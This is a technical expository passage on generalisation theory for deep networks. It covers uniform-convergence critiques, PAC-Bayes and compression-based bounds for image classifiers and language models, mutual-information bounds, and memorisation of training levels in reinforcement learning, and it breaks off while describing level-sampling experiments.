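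A useful surrogate is hard to find. If the surrogate discards nothing, it is the original classifier, and the equation reduces to the gap equalling itself. Discarding everything leads to a similar tautology. In the bit-string example, Negrea and colleagues could also calculate the population error directly, so they did not need the bound. For a deep network trained on photographs, researchers would have to work out which information to discard and then bound the change in population error by some other method.

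### Considering only predictors that fit the sample

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies linear regression with a few useful features and a huge number of "junk" features unrelated to the label. The minimum-norm solution fits every noisy label exactly, so its training error is zero, but with enough data its population error still approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest possible value. Its generalisation gap therefore also approaches σ².

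Two-sided bounds fail here too. A bound that covers all predictors with a norm no larger than that of the minimum-norm solution grows without limit, and one that covers only the algorithm's typical outputs is still at least 3σ². In the extreme case with only junk features, a predictor trained on a sample with those features reversed in sign predicts exactly −y on the original inputs instead of y. Each prediction is off by 2y, so its average squared error there is 4σ², which is 3σ² more than its population error of σ².

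However, this predictor fits the original sample badly, so training on that sample would not produce it. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider only predictors with zero error on the sample actually drawn. They prove that, among those whose norm is at most α times the minimum, the worst population error approaches α²σ². At α = 1 this is σ², which is exactly right. If the norm is 10% above the minimum, the error is at most 1.21σ² in the limit. In this setting, a low norm and a perfect fit together guarantee a low population error, though neither is enough alone.

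Restricting the class in this way is standard for learning without label noise, and Vapnik and Leslie Valiant used it in the 1980s. It was hard to apply here because the constants in the bound have to be exact. An earlier general result has the right form but includes a factor of up to 200,000 × log³(n).

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression on any normally distributed data. If a predictor fits all n examples exactly and its norm is at most N (with N no smaller than the norm of the true coefficients), then

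population error ≤ (1 + a small term) × N² × V / n

where V is the sum of the variances of the features. For example, take n = 1,000, V = 10, σ² = 1 and a very large number of weak features, with a negligible signal. The smallest squared norm that fits the noise is about σ²n/V = 100, so the bound is 100 × 10/1,000 = 1, which equals σ². At this norm there is almost no slack.

These results show that uniform convergence can sometimes explain how a model that fits noise still generalises. But they cover only linear models. The proof by Koehler and colleagues also needs normally distributed inputs, though they know of no reason why the result should be limited to such inputs. For another linear model, which takes random features as inputs, Yang and collaborators found that the same approach gives an informative but loose bound for the minimum-norm solution.

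### One-sided bounds

The bad sample in Nagarajan and Kolter's proof has a high training error and a low population error, but the concern in practice is the reverse. A one-sided bound limits only the population error minus the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof does not cover such bounds, but argue that existing techniques in effect bound both directions. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

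Zhou and colleagues point out that a good one-sided bound always exists when the algorithm works. In the linear example, every classifier in the smallest class has a population error near zero, so its population error can exceed its training error by only a tiny amount. But proving the bound this way requires already knowing that the classifiers have low population error, which is what the bound was supposed to show.

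In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) close this loophole by requiring the same bound to work for every direction the signal might have, since a theorist would not normally know the direction in advance. The class must therefore include the classifiers that training would produce for each possible direction, many of which may perform poorly for the true direction. They prove that, under this requirement, one-sided uniform convergence bounds also fail when the signal is below a certain strength relative to the noise.

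They also prove that training can succeed in this range. Classifiers with nearly the largest possible margin have almost no test error, both in the linear problem and for a two-layer network on a task that no linear classifier can solve. A classifier with half the largest margin may fail completely. A classical margin bound cannot describe such a sharp change, because it only doubles or quadruples when the margin halves. Glasgow and colleagues get a guarantee where uniform convergence gives none, but their results depend on the exact form of the data and require the number of dimensions to exceed the number of examples by a constant factor.

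### Limits on any estimate made from the training sample

Gastpar and colleagues ask more broadly whether any formula can estimate the population error well from the training sample and the learned function. This question does not depend on uniform convergence. They call a hypothesis class estimable with accuracy ε if some formula's estimate is within ε of the population error, with high probability, for every learning algorithm and every distribution that the class can fit perfectly.

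If a class is overparameterised, with VC dimension d and at most d/2 training examples, no formula can reliably estimate the generalisation gap to better than about 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points.

The argument compares two learners on d = 100,000 photographs that the class can label in every possible way. The true labels are chosen by coin toss, and each learner receives 50,000 of the photographs as a training sample. One learner ignores the sample and always outputs the same labelling, which happens to be the true one, so its population error is 0%. The other learner fits the sample and guesses the remaining labels. It gets half of those wrong, so its population error is about 25%.

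In both cases the formula receives 50,000 labelled photographs and a function that fits them perfectly. These inputs are not enough to determine whether the function also labels the remaining photographs correctly. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 12.5 points in one of the two cases, and Gastpar and colleagues prove that every formula fails about half the time for at least one of these kinds of learner. Held-out data avoid the problem because they contain labels that the learner has not used.

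Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers most norm, margin and sharpness bounds for large networks. Since these bounds must hold for the learner that guesses, they must be loose for the one that is right. The theorem doesn't prove that a particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on real photographs. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, it assumes no relation between the photographs and their labels, so a bound could fail on coin-toss labels and still be accurate in practice.

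### When the formula also receives the algorithm

A learner that always outputs the same labelling is easy to recognise from its description, so Gastpar and colleagues next allow the formula to depend on a full description of the algorithm. They then find a trade-off between learning well and being able to estimate the error. If an algorithm learns some targets well, and the sample is too small to distinguish them from other targets in the class, no formula can reliably estimate the algorithm's error for all targets.

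A parity function, for example, uses some of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the inputs have three bits and the training sample consists of 100 with label 1 and 010 with label 0. Two parity functions fit this sample. One uses only the first bit, and the other uses the first and third. They disagree on every input whose third bit is 1, which is half of all inputs.

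An algorithm that ignores the third bit whenever it can will output the parity of the first bit. Its population error is 0% or 50%, depending on the target, even though the sample and algorithm are the same. A formula based only on the sample and algorithm therefore gives the same estimate for both targets. The best estimates are 25%, which is always off by 25 points, and 0% or 50%, which are right for one target and off by 50 points for the other.

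Gastpar and colleagues prove a limit on estimates for larger parity problems. It applies when a deterministic algorithm has this kind of bias and is trained on at least six examples, but no more examples than there are bits. Every estimate then has some target on which it is off by at least 25 percentage points more than 32% of the time. With 11 possible labels instead of two, the error is either 0% or 91%. Estimates are then off by about 45 points more than 40% of the time, while guessing between the two values with a coin toss would fail 50% of the time.

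Gastpar and colleagues see two kinds of assumption that would allow a tight bound. The first specifies the data distributions for which the bound is meant to be tight. For the cat classifier, it would have to state some property of photographs with real labels that is missing when the labels are coin tosses. The second is about the algorithm, and implies that it cannot learn any of the families of targets that cause the trade-off. This second kind may be hard to justify for neural networks, since simple networks can represent parities and some special architectures can learn a suitable subset of them by gradient descent.

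They accept that other researchers may reject their definition of overparameterisation, or not care whether a bound is tight in every case. An engineer can check whether a bound is tight for one trained network by comparing it with the error on held-out data, so the theorem matters more to someone who wants to trust a bound without that check.

### Chan's assessment

Chan uses "deep learning theory" to mean the attempt to explain the behaviour of trained networks with the bounds of statistical learning theory. He writes that the random-label experiment arguably killed this programme, though he admits that this is an exaggeration and that no single paper ever kills a field. He takes a kinder view of infinite-width theory in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, but still calls that experiment and Nagarajan and Kolter's results "genuinely damning" for the older approaches based on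 PAC-Bayes and uniform convergence.

The MNIST measurements support him on norm-based bounds for standard networks, which were vacuous and moved in the wrong direction. "Damning" is too strong for uniform convergence as a whole, because Koehler and colleagues used it to obtain the right error for models that fit noise. But none of the replies produced an informative bound for a deep network trained on photographs.

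It is also less clear whether PAC-Bayes bounds fail. Nagarajan and Kolter noted in 2019 that some bounds were already small, but only for networks that researchers had modified, for instance by compressing them or adding random noise to their weights. They suggested that these changes may work by suppressing the part of the weights that has memorised noise.

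## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds that are not vacuous

The small bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged in 2019 are based on a modified union bound. The ordinary union bound gives every function in the class the same guarantee, so in a class of 2^32,000,000 networks, even a very simple network gets a useless guarantee. The modified version can give some functions a better guarantee than others, as long as theorists choose those functions before seeing the data.

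### The weighted union bound

A prior P gives every function h in the class a positive weight P(h), and the weights add up to at most 1. Give each function its own margin ε(h), chosen so that Hoeffding's limit on the chance of exceeding it equals P(h) × δ:

exp(−2n × ε(h)²) = P(h) × δ

By the union bound, the chance that any function exceeds its margin is then at most δ, because the weights add up to at most 1. Solving for ε(h) gives a limit that holds for every h at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

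gap(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Wilson (2025) gives this proof in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and calls the result the countable hypothesis bound. With equal weights of 1/|H|, it is the ordinary union bound. But if a theorist gives one network a weight of 1/1,000, that network's penalty with 50,000 photographs is 1.0 percentage point, however many other networks share the remaining weight.

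The bound is correct even if the prior is not a sensible belief about which function is right. It is just loose if training finds a function with a tiny prior weight. The theorist must still fix the prior weights without looking at the training data. Otherwise she could give the trained network a weight of 1, which would amount to treating the training photographs as held-out data.

### From file size to a bound

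Computer files provide a convenient prior. Suppose a program stores every network as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Weights of 2^(−length) then add up to at most 1. The strings 0, 10 and 11, for example, have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. For a network stored in C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is C × ln 2, so

gap(h) ≤ √( (C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With δ = 0.05, the penalties are:

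| File size | Penalty, 10,000 examples | Penalty, 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.059 |

Ordinary files need extra information to mark where they end, which adds about 2 ln C to the numerator. The figures for 10,000 examples stay the same after rounding.

C only has to cover the result of training. It can leave out the architecture, the program that loads the network and the random starting weights, because these are the same for every network in the class. Even so, a penalty of 10 percentage points with 50,000 photographs allows only about 1,400 bits, compared with 32 million bits for an uncompressed network with a million parameters.

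Unlike a bound on the whole class, this one can distinguish learning from memorising. A network that has memorised random labels for 50,000 photographs in ten classes contains all those labels. Almost every list of random labels that long takes at least 166,000 bits to store, so the network's penalty is at least 107 percentage points. A network trained on the true labels may fit into a much smaller file.

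### PAC-Bayes bounds

Often the exact weights do not matter, because many nearby settings work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") take advantage of this. They apply to a probability distribution Q over models, and whoever uses the classifier draws a model from Q at random for each prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q departs from the prior:

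KL(Q‖P) = average over models h drawn from Q of ln( Q(h)/P(h) )

If Q always picks the same model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the same term as before. Suppose P is spread evenly over 1,024 models. The divergence for a single model is then ln 1,024 = 6.9 nats, or ten bits. If 64 of the models work equally well and Q is spread evenly over those, the divergence is ln 16 = 2.8 nats, or four bits, because there is no need to specify which of the 64 to use.

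Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state a standard form of the theorem, due to David McAllester and later tightened by Andreas Maurer. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once:

average pop(h) ≤ average train(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Both averages are over models drawn from Q. The bound holds for every Q, so researchers can search for the Q that minimises the right-hand side.

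For a neural network, P and Q are usually normal distributions. P can be centred on the starting weights and Q on the trained weights, both with random noise of standard deviation s on every weight. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two centres, divided by 2s². If the distance is 5 and s is 0.1, the divergence is 1,250, and the penalty with 50,000 examples is 11 points. If the network stays accurate only with noise as small as 0.05, the divergence is 5,000 and the penalty 22 points. Networks whose training error barely changes when their weights move therefore get better bounds. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for such weights, is based on the same idea.

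Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, count a sharper version among the tightest known:

kl(average train, average pop) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

where kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). It helps most when the training error is low. If the noisy network in the example makes no training errors at s = 0.1, its population error is at most 2.5%, compared with 11% from the square-root formula.

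### The first informative bounds for image classifiers

In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana used PAC-Bayes to get informative bounds for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended this to networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of weights by minimising the bound directly. They started from a network trained on the two-class version of MNIST, replaced each weight with a normal distribution, and adjusted each distribution's centre and amount of noise. For the network with 600 hidden units, the bound calculated from the 55,000 training images alone was 16.1%, while the noisy network's test error was 3.4%. The bound covers the noisy network, not the original trained network. When they trained on random labels instead, the bound was vacuous.

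Wenda Zhou and collaborators (2019) obtained the first informative bound for ImageNet by removing some of a network's weights, rounding the others and measuring the length of the resulting code. Their bound used no extra data. It applies to the compressed network and limits its error to 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Sanae Lotfi and collaborators (2022) got smaller files by changing how the network is trained. They let the weights move only within a random low-dimensional subspace, so that a short list of coordinates describes the whole trained network, and then rounded those coordinates. On CIFAR-10, their upper bound on the error of a network with millions of parameters was 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

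That figure relies on a prior learned from part of the training set. Researchers train a first network on that part, centre the prior on it, and calculate the bound on the remaining examples. The final network can still train on all the data. The penalty for moving away from the prior is much smaller, because the final network only has to be close to an already trained one. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) avoids splitting the data by taking the prior from a differentially private training run, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the result. The prior can then use the whole training set, but the bound gains an extra term. On MNIST, this gave informative bounds for overparameterised networks with ordinary weight matrices.

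### Language models

A language model's loss on a token has no upper limit, since the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Lotfi and collaborators (2024) bounded the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.01, the loss on any token is then at most about 22 bits.

To make the file small, they trained a version of GPT-2 through a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of additional weights, and confined those weights to a random subspace. The bound for this restricted model was about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, object that such compression makes the language model substantially worse.

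Later bounds count individual tokens as examples instead of whole passages, which makes n far larger. They need a different inequality from Hoeffding's, because each token depends on the ones before it, but the file-size formula still gives a rough estimate of the penalty. A model of any size, trained on twenty tokens per parameter and stored at four bits per parameter, would have a penalty of √(4 × ln 2 / 40), or 0.26 times the range of the loss.

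Marc Finzi and collaborators (2025) improved on this by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In their bound, the number of parameters per token stays constant as compute-optimal models grow, but the loss varies less and rounding the weights does less damage, so the bound on the gap falls. The bound applies to pretrained models with rounded weights and needs no data beyond the training text.

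In single-pass pretraining, the running training loss already estimates the loss on new text, so these results are more useful as explanations than as guarantees.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) bounds the error of a language model's prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prior is the probability P that a language model assigns to the text of the prompt. For "Does this input contain hate speech?", ln(1/P) was 39.6 when the model had no context, and 26.9 when it was given a short introduction to a hate-speech classification task. With the same introduction, an automated search found the shorter prompt "Is this hate speech?", for which ln(1/P) was 17.4. The bound on this prompt's error was 46.8%, with 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. The bound applies to the unmodified Gemini 2.0 Flash model with that prompt, and uses at most 160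 labelled examples. It is only slightly below the 50% error of random guessing, but with so few examples a bound on the weights would be vacuous.

### Reinforcement learning with a tiny update

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of a language model after reinforcement learning. The prior includes the pretrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, so only the change made by later training counts towards the file size.

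They first train a teacher model with an ordinary adapter. A student then writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student's update consists of only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all, each rounded to one of five values. The bound depends only on the final student and its training accuracy, so the teacher's size doesn't affect it.

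For mathematics, the update takes 7,726 bits and the dataset has 456,285 prompts, which gives a penalty of 7.7 points. Randomness in the model's answers adds about one point. Estimating the training accuracy from 4,096 of the prompts adds another 2.2 points. In the four subjects tested (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries), the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

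The guarantee applies to the student with its rounded update, not to the teacher. The student's accuracy was 84% to 97% of the teacher's. The method needs no separate test set, but it assumes that the base model did not depend on the training prompts. This is hard to check for published mathematics problems, which may have been in the pretraining data.

### Certifying an unmodified network

Bazinet and colleagues avoid changing the network they want to certify. They train a simpler surrogate g, for which an informative bound exists, and compare its predictions with those of the original network f. Whenever f is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two networks disagree. So:

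pop(f) ≤ pop(g) + chance that f and g disagree on a new example

The disagreement can be measured on unlabelled photographs, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. A binomial calculation then turns the measured rate into an upper limit on the true rate that holds with high probability.

They certified a small convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.5%, and a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.8%. The bounds hold with 99% confidence:

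| Surrogate | Bound, MNIST | Bound, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Pretrained network with a compressed adapter | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Network with random noise in its weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Network described by a selected part of the training data | 3.9% | 57.1% |

A recent norm-based bound for the same unmodified ResNet18 came to about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

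Bazinet and colleagues also computed bounds for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify product reviews. The surrogates' files were about two kilobytes. For a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while their test losses were 0.012 and 0.010. GPT-2's bound was looser because its surrogate performed much worse than the original model.

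### Wilson's claim

Wilson argues that these bounds already explain the behaviour that made deep learning seem mysterious, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He replies to Zhang and colleagues that huge networks are simple by a precise measure, their compressed file size.

His main idea is a soft inductive bias, which allows every solution but favours simpler ones. His example is a polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows steeply for higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve, despite having far more coefficients than it needs, and it also fits pure noise exactly. A class that can fit noise is therefore not a problem if training favours simple functions whenever they fit the data.

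Wilson explains overparameterisation in the same way. A larger network can fit more functions, and he cites evidence that, after training, it can often be stored in less memory than a smaller one. The first effect lowers the bound by reducing the training error, and the second by reducing the penalty. He also points to experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found some with a low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent, which suggests that solutions that generalise well greatly outnumber those that don't.

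The argument is convincing for networks that could memorise noise but were trained on clean labels. It is weaker for benign overfitting in the stricter sense, where a network memorises some wrong labels and still predicts well. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a ten-class task are wrong at random. The network's file then has to contain about 0.79 bits of noise per training example, so its size grows in proportion to n. Even the sharper formula for networks with zero training error can't give a bound below 42%, however large the training set, though the lowest possible error on such labels is 10%. Every memorised label raises the bound, even if memorising it does no harm on new photographs. Koehler and colleagues' bound for linear models does not have this problem.

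### When the certified model is a substitute

In most of these results, the model with the guarantee is not the one that people would use. This matters for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, which generalised despite memorising noise. Keeping only its signal weight and setting the 10,000 noise weights to zero gives a classifier that can be described in 15 bits, enough to state which weight was kept and its sign. With 100 examples, the penalty is about 26 points. The resulting bound is informative, but it applies to a classifier without the noise that made the original difficult to explain.

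Wilson answers that networks trained in a random subspace often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, and that we learn something about the original network from being able to compress it so far. He adds that the recent bounds for language models with billions of parameters don't require this kind of compression.

This defence is stronger in some cases than in others. Zhu and colleagues' student keeps most of the teacher's accuracy, but the compressed surrogate that Bazinet and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 15.0%, compared with 5.8% for the original. Most of the bound on the original therefore comes from the surrogate's mistakes and its disagreement with the original. The bound is valid for the original network, but it explains little about why that network is so much more accurate than its surrogate.

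### Comparison with held-out data

An informative bound can still give a much weaker guarantee than a test on held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues set aside 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. If they had used the images' labels, Hoeffding's inequality would have limited the ResNet18's error to about 7.4%, compared with 17.4% for their best surrogate.

Their tightest certificates also come from something close to a held-out test. The best surrogate trains on a random part of the data, and testing it on the rest gives its bound. Even the PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 had trained on 60% to 70% of the training set before they calculated its bound on the remainder. Its divergence from the prior was only 1.6, much less than the roughly 10 that the formula adds for confidence. This means it had hardly changed since pretraining, so the remaining examples were almost a test set.

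In the reinforcement learning experiments, the final teacher and student runs each took 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics prompts. The rest could have served as held-out data. Zhu and colleagues' own formula for a separate set gives a margin of 2.4 points for 4,096 fresh prompts with 64 answers each, and the same argument would apply to the teacher.

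PAC-Bayes should be most useful when data are scarce, because holding out examples for testing then leaves too few for training. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial classification tasks with one input variable and 30 or 60 examples. They generated 80,000 tasks and used them to optimise both the learning methods and the bounds, so that each approach could do as well as possible.

The result depended on which held-out bound was used for comparison. The binomial tail bound is the exact calculation, and the Chernoff bound is a common approximation to it. If a classifier makes one mistake on 18 held-out examples, the Chernoff bound limits its error to 24% with 90% confidence, and the binomial bound limits it to 20%. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound but looser than the binomial bound. Foong and colleagues also proved that the standard PAC-Bayes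 argument can at best match the Chernoff bound when the final distribution equals the prior, so matching the binomial bound would require a new kind of proof.

But the classifier with the tightest guarantee, which came from held-out data, was less accurate. When 40% of the data was used for training or for the prior, its true error was about twice that of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which could learn from all the examples. Someone with 30 labelled examples may reasonably prefer the more accurate classifier, even with a slightly looser guarantee. With 50,000 examples, holding out a few thousand usually increases the error only slightly.

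Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept that a held-out bound would be tighter than theirs, but say it gives "no structural insight". They certify GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B by replacing the activations in one layer with combinations of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active features. Their penalty depends on how many features the data activate, and the bound becomes informative with about 50,000 evaluation samples. Because they freeze the language model before collecting those samples, the penalty covers the choice of features and doesn't show how the model avoided overfitting during training.

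### Why trained networks can be compressed

A file-size bound shows that a network with a low training error and a small file will generalise. A complete explanation would also have to show why training finds such a network when most functions that fit the data are complicated. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, looked for part of the answer in the architecture. They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible input patterns and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. When they drew the weights at random, any given simple function came up far more often than any given complicated one. The number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, but the probability of each function roughly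 halved, so the networks were about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity.

They then weakened this preference by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, which is possible in networks with tanh units. Both kinds of network trained on 64 of the patterns until they made no errors, then predicted the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference generalised much worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complicated.

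Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average function, but this was not enough to offset the far greater number of complicated ones. A tendency towards simplicity is therefore not an adequate explanation unless it is strong enough to outweigh that difference in number.

The experiment supports Wilson's view that a preference for simple functions can make a very flexible network generalise. It also shows that this preference depends on details such as the starting weights. A file-size bound reflects those details only through their effect on the trained network. The preference helps only if the target function is simple. For photographs, researchers would still have to show that the rule connecting pixels to labels is the kind of simple function the network prefers.

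## How a bound is used to plan an experiment

Even when a bound is too loose to guarantee anything, researchers can use it to decide what to change. They can try to reduce a quantity in the formula that makes the bound larger, then measure whether the actual generalisation gap also shrinks.

### From a bound to an intervention

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a proved bound on the gap.
2. Pick a term in it that a change in training could reduce.
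3. Find a measurable stand-in for the term, because the term itself is often impossible to calculate.
4. Change the training procedure so that the stand-in falls.
5. Measure the gap on held-out data, along with the training and test errors.

For example, the makers of the cat classifier could start from the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which contains the product of the layers' spectral norms. They would train the network with and without a penalty on large norms, check that the penalty reduced the product, and use 10,000 held-out photographs to compare the two networks' generalisation gaps. Researchers have run similar experiments with sharpness, margins and, in domain adaptation, the difference between two datasets.

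### What a falling bound proves

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1. The gap is 0.05 and the bound is 3.0. A change in training then lowers the bound to 1.5. The new gap could still be 0.02, 0.05 or 0.30, because neither bound excludes any possible gap.

Before the change, the bound was 3 and the gap was 0.05, so the slack (the bound minus the gap) was 2.95. The change lowered the bound to 1.5. If the gap is still 0.05, the slack is now 1.45, and the change has improved only the bound. The gap falls only if the slack falls by less than the bound does. Researchers who use a bound as a guide in effect assume that this will happen. They may assume, for instance, that the gap's share of the bound does not grow as the bound shrinks. Here that share was one sixtieth, so if the assumption holds, the new gap would be at most 0.025.

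The proof of the bound does not support this assumption, because it shows that the slack is not negative but not how the slack changes from one network to another. Calculating the slack requires the true gap, which nobody can derive, so only an experiment can check the assumption, and only for the networks and data it uses. The assumption sometimes fails badly. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, the bounds rose with the size of the training set while the test error fell.

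If an upper bound on the generalisation gap drops below the old gap, the gap must have fallen. For example, a drop in the bound from 3.0 to 0.04 proves this if the old gap was above 0.04. Bounds for deep networks are rarely that low.

### Descriptive and prescriptive theory

The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora distinguishes descriptive theory from prescriptive theory. He imagines a patient who sleeps badly and is always tired. A doctor who diagnoses a "sleep disorder" without an examination has only named the complaint, but one who examines the patient and finds a growth in the sinus that causes sleep apnoea can recommend removing it.

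Arora considers VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and PAC-Bayes bounds descriptive, meaning that they diagnose poor generalisation but don't show an engineer what to fix. Suppose a network gets all 100 training photographs right and all 100 held-out photographs wrong. If we reverse the labels of the held-out photographs, the same network fits all 200. The held-out photographs were chosen at random, so the network's class can fit randomly reversed labels, which means that its Rademacher complexity is high. This diagnosis follows from the failure itself. For a large network, the only practical way to show that the complexity is high is to train the network and test it on held-out data, which engineers do anyway.

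Arora saw more promise in bounds that depend on the trained weights, such as those of Bartlett and colleagues. But a term's presence in such a bound does not show that it affects the generalisation gap. The term can guide changes to training only if reducing it also reduces the gap or, better, the test error.

### The mutual-information bound

One bound that researchers have used in this way comes from Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, it is

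expected gap ≤ √( I / 2n )

where I is the mutual information between the training set and the trained weights, measured in nats. Perlaza and Zou's exact formula for the Gibbs algorithm contains the same quantity.

The proof compares two ways of pairing a network with a sample of n photographs. If the network trained on the sample, its average loss there is the training error. If the sample is fresh, the expected loss is the population error. Mutual information measures how much the two kinds of pair differ, and a standard inequality gives, for every number λ,

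I ≥ λ × gap − λ²/8n

The right-hand side is largest at λ = 4n × gap, where it equals 2n × gap². Solving for the gap gives the bound.

In the coin example used for Perlaza and Zou's formula, n is 1 and I is 0.111, so the bound is 0.236. The true gap is 0.231, just below the bound. If the algorithm always picks the model that matches the toss, I rises to ln 2, the bound to 0.59 and the gap to 0.5. If it ignores the toss, I, the bound and the gap are all zero.

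For a large network, the mutual information I could be so high that this bound is no better than the union bound, but it may be far lower if the weights retain little about the particular photographs. Unlike VC dimension, mutual information depends on the data distribution and the training algorithm as well as the class.

Xu and Raginsky intended the bound as a guide to designing algorithms. They considered an algorithm that minimises the training error plus I/β, where β sets the balance between the two. Because I depends on the unknown distribution, they replaced it with an upper limit based on a preference, fixed in advance, among weights. The Gibbs algorithm with a temperature of 1/β minimises the new sum, and its expected gap is at most β/2n. With 50,000 photographs and β = 5,000, the limit is 5 percentage points. A smaller β lowers the limit but allows a higher training error. They also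 suggested adding noise to the training data or the weights, or rounding the weights.

If training involves no randomness and both the data and the weights are continuous, I is infinite and the bound is vacuous, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility* (2023) describes a learning problem where the bound stays loose even with noise added to the weights, and does not follow the true gap.

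Newer versions avoid the infinite term by pairing each training example with an unused one. They measure only how much the trained model reveals about which example in each pair it was trained on, which is at most one bit per pair. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) describes these versions as often informative for ordinary datasets. They do not directly cover learners whose decisions affect the data they see next, but the paper extends them to some such problems, including bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards.

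### Agents that memorise their training levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so single observations are not independent draws. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, treat whole levels of a video game as the training examples instead. The gap is the agent's average score on its training levels minus its average score on new levels, since a higher score is better. If all expected scores lie between −C/2 and C/2, then

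average size of the gap ≤ C × √( 2I / n )

where n is the number of training levels and I is the mutual information between the set of training levels and the learned policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions.

Bertran and colleagues compare an agent with a large generalisation gap to a speedrunner, a player who knows a level by heart and takes a running jump because they know the landing point is safe. This is the best way to play a familiar level but reckless on a new one. They prove that a policy that ignores which level it is in may score worse on the training levels than one that uses this information. Maximising the training score can therefore encourage memorising.

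As a remedy, they divided the training levels into groups and trained a separate policy for each group on top of shared layers. They used the average of these policies to play the game, both to collect training data and on new levels. A shortcut that works in only one group has less influence on the average.

They tested this on CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin earns 10 points. With 500 training levels, an ordinary agent averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones, a gap of 2.27. The averaged policy scored 9.54 and 8.23, a gap of 1.31. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored 9.14 and 9.05. The averaged policy was also closer to that agent's policy than the ordinary agent's policy was. These comparisons show that the method worked, but they don't measure how much the mutual information fell.

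### Choosing which levels to play

Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) carried out all five steps in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated from random seeds. They then tested the agents on other levels.

They used a classifier's accuracy at identifying levels as a proxy for the information term. The classifier was given the activity that a single screen produced in the last layer shared by the agent's two outputs (its choice of action and its prediction of its future score), and it predicted which of the 200 levels the agent was playing. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

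The experiment varied how often the agent played each level, using three sampling rules. Uniform sampling, the usual rule, picks all levels equally often. Value-loss sampling, which Minqi Jiang and collaborators introduced in 2021 as prioritised level replay, favours levels where the agent predicts its future score badly. The third rule directly favours levels that are hard for the classifier to recognise.

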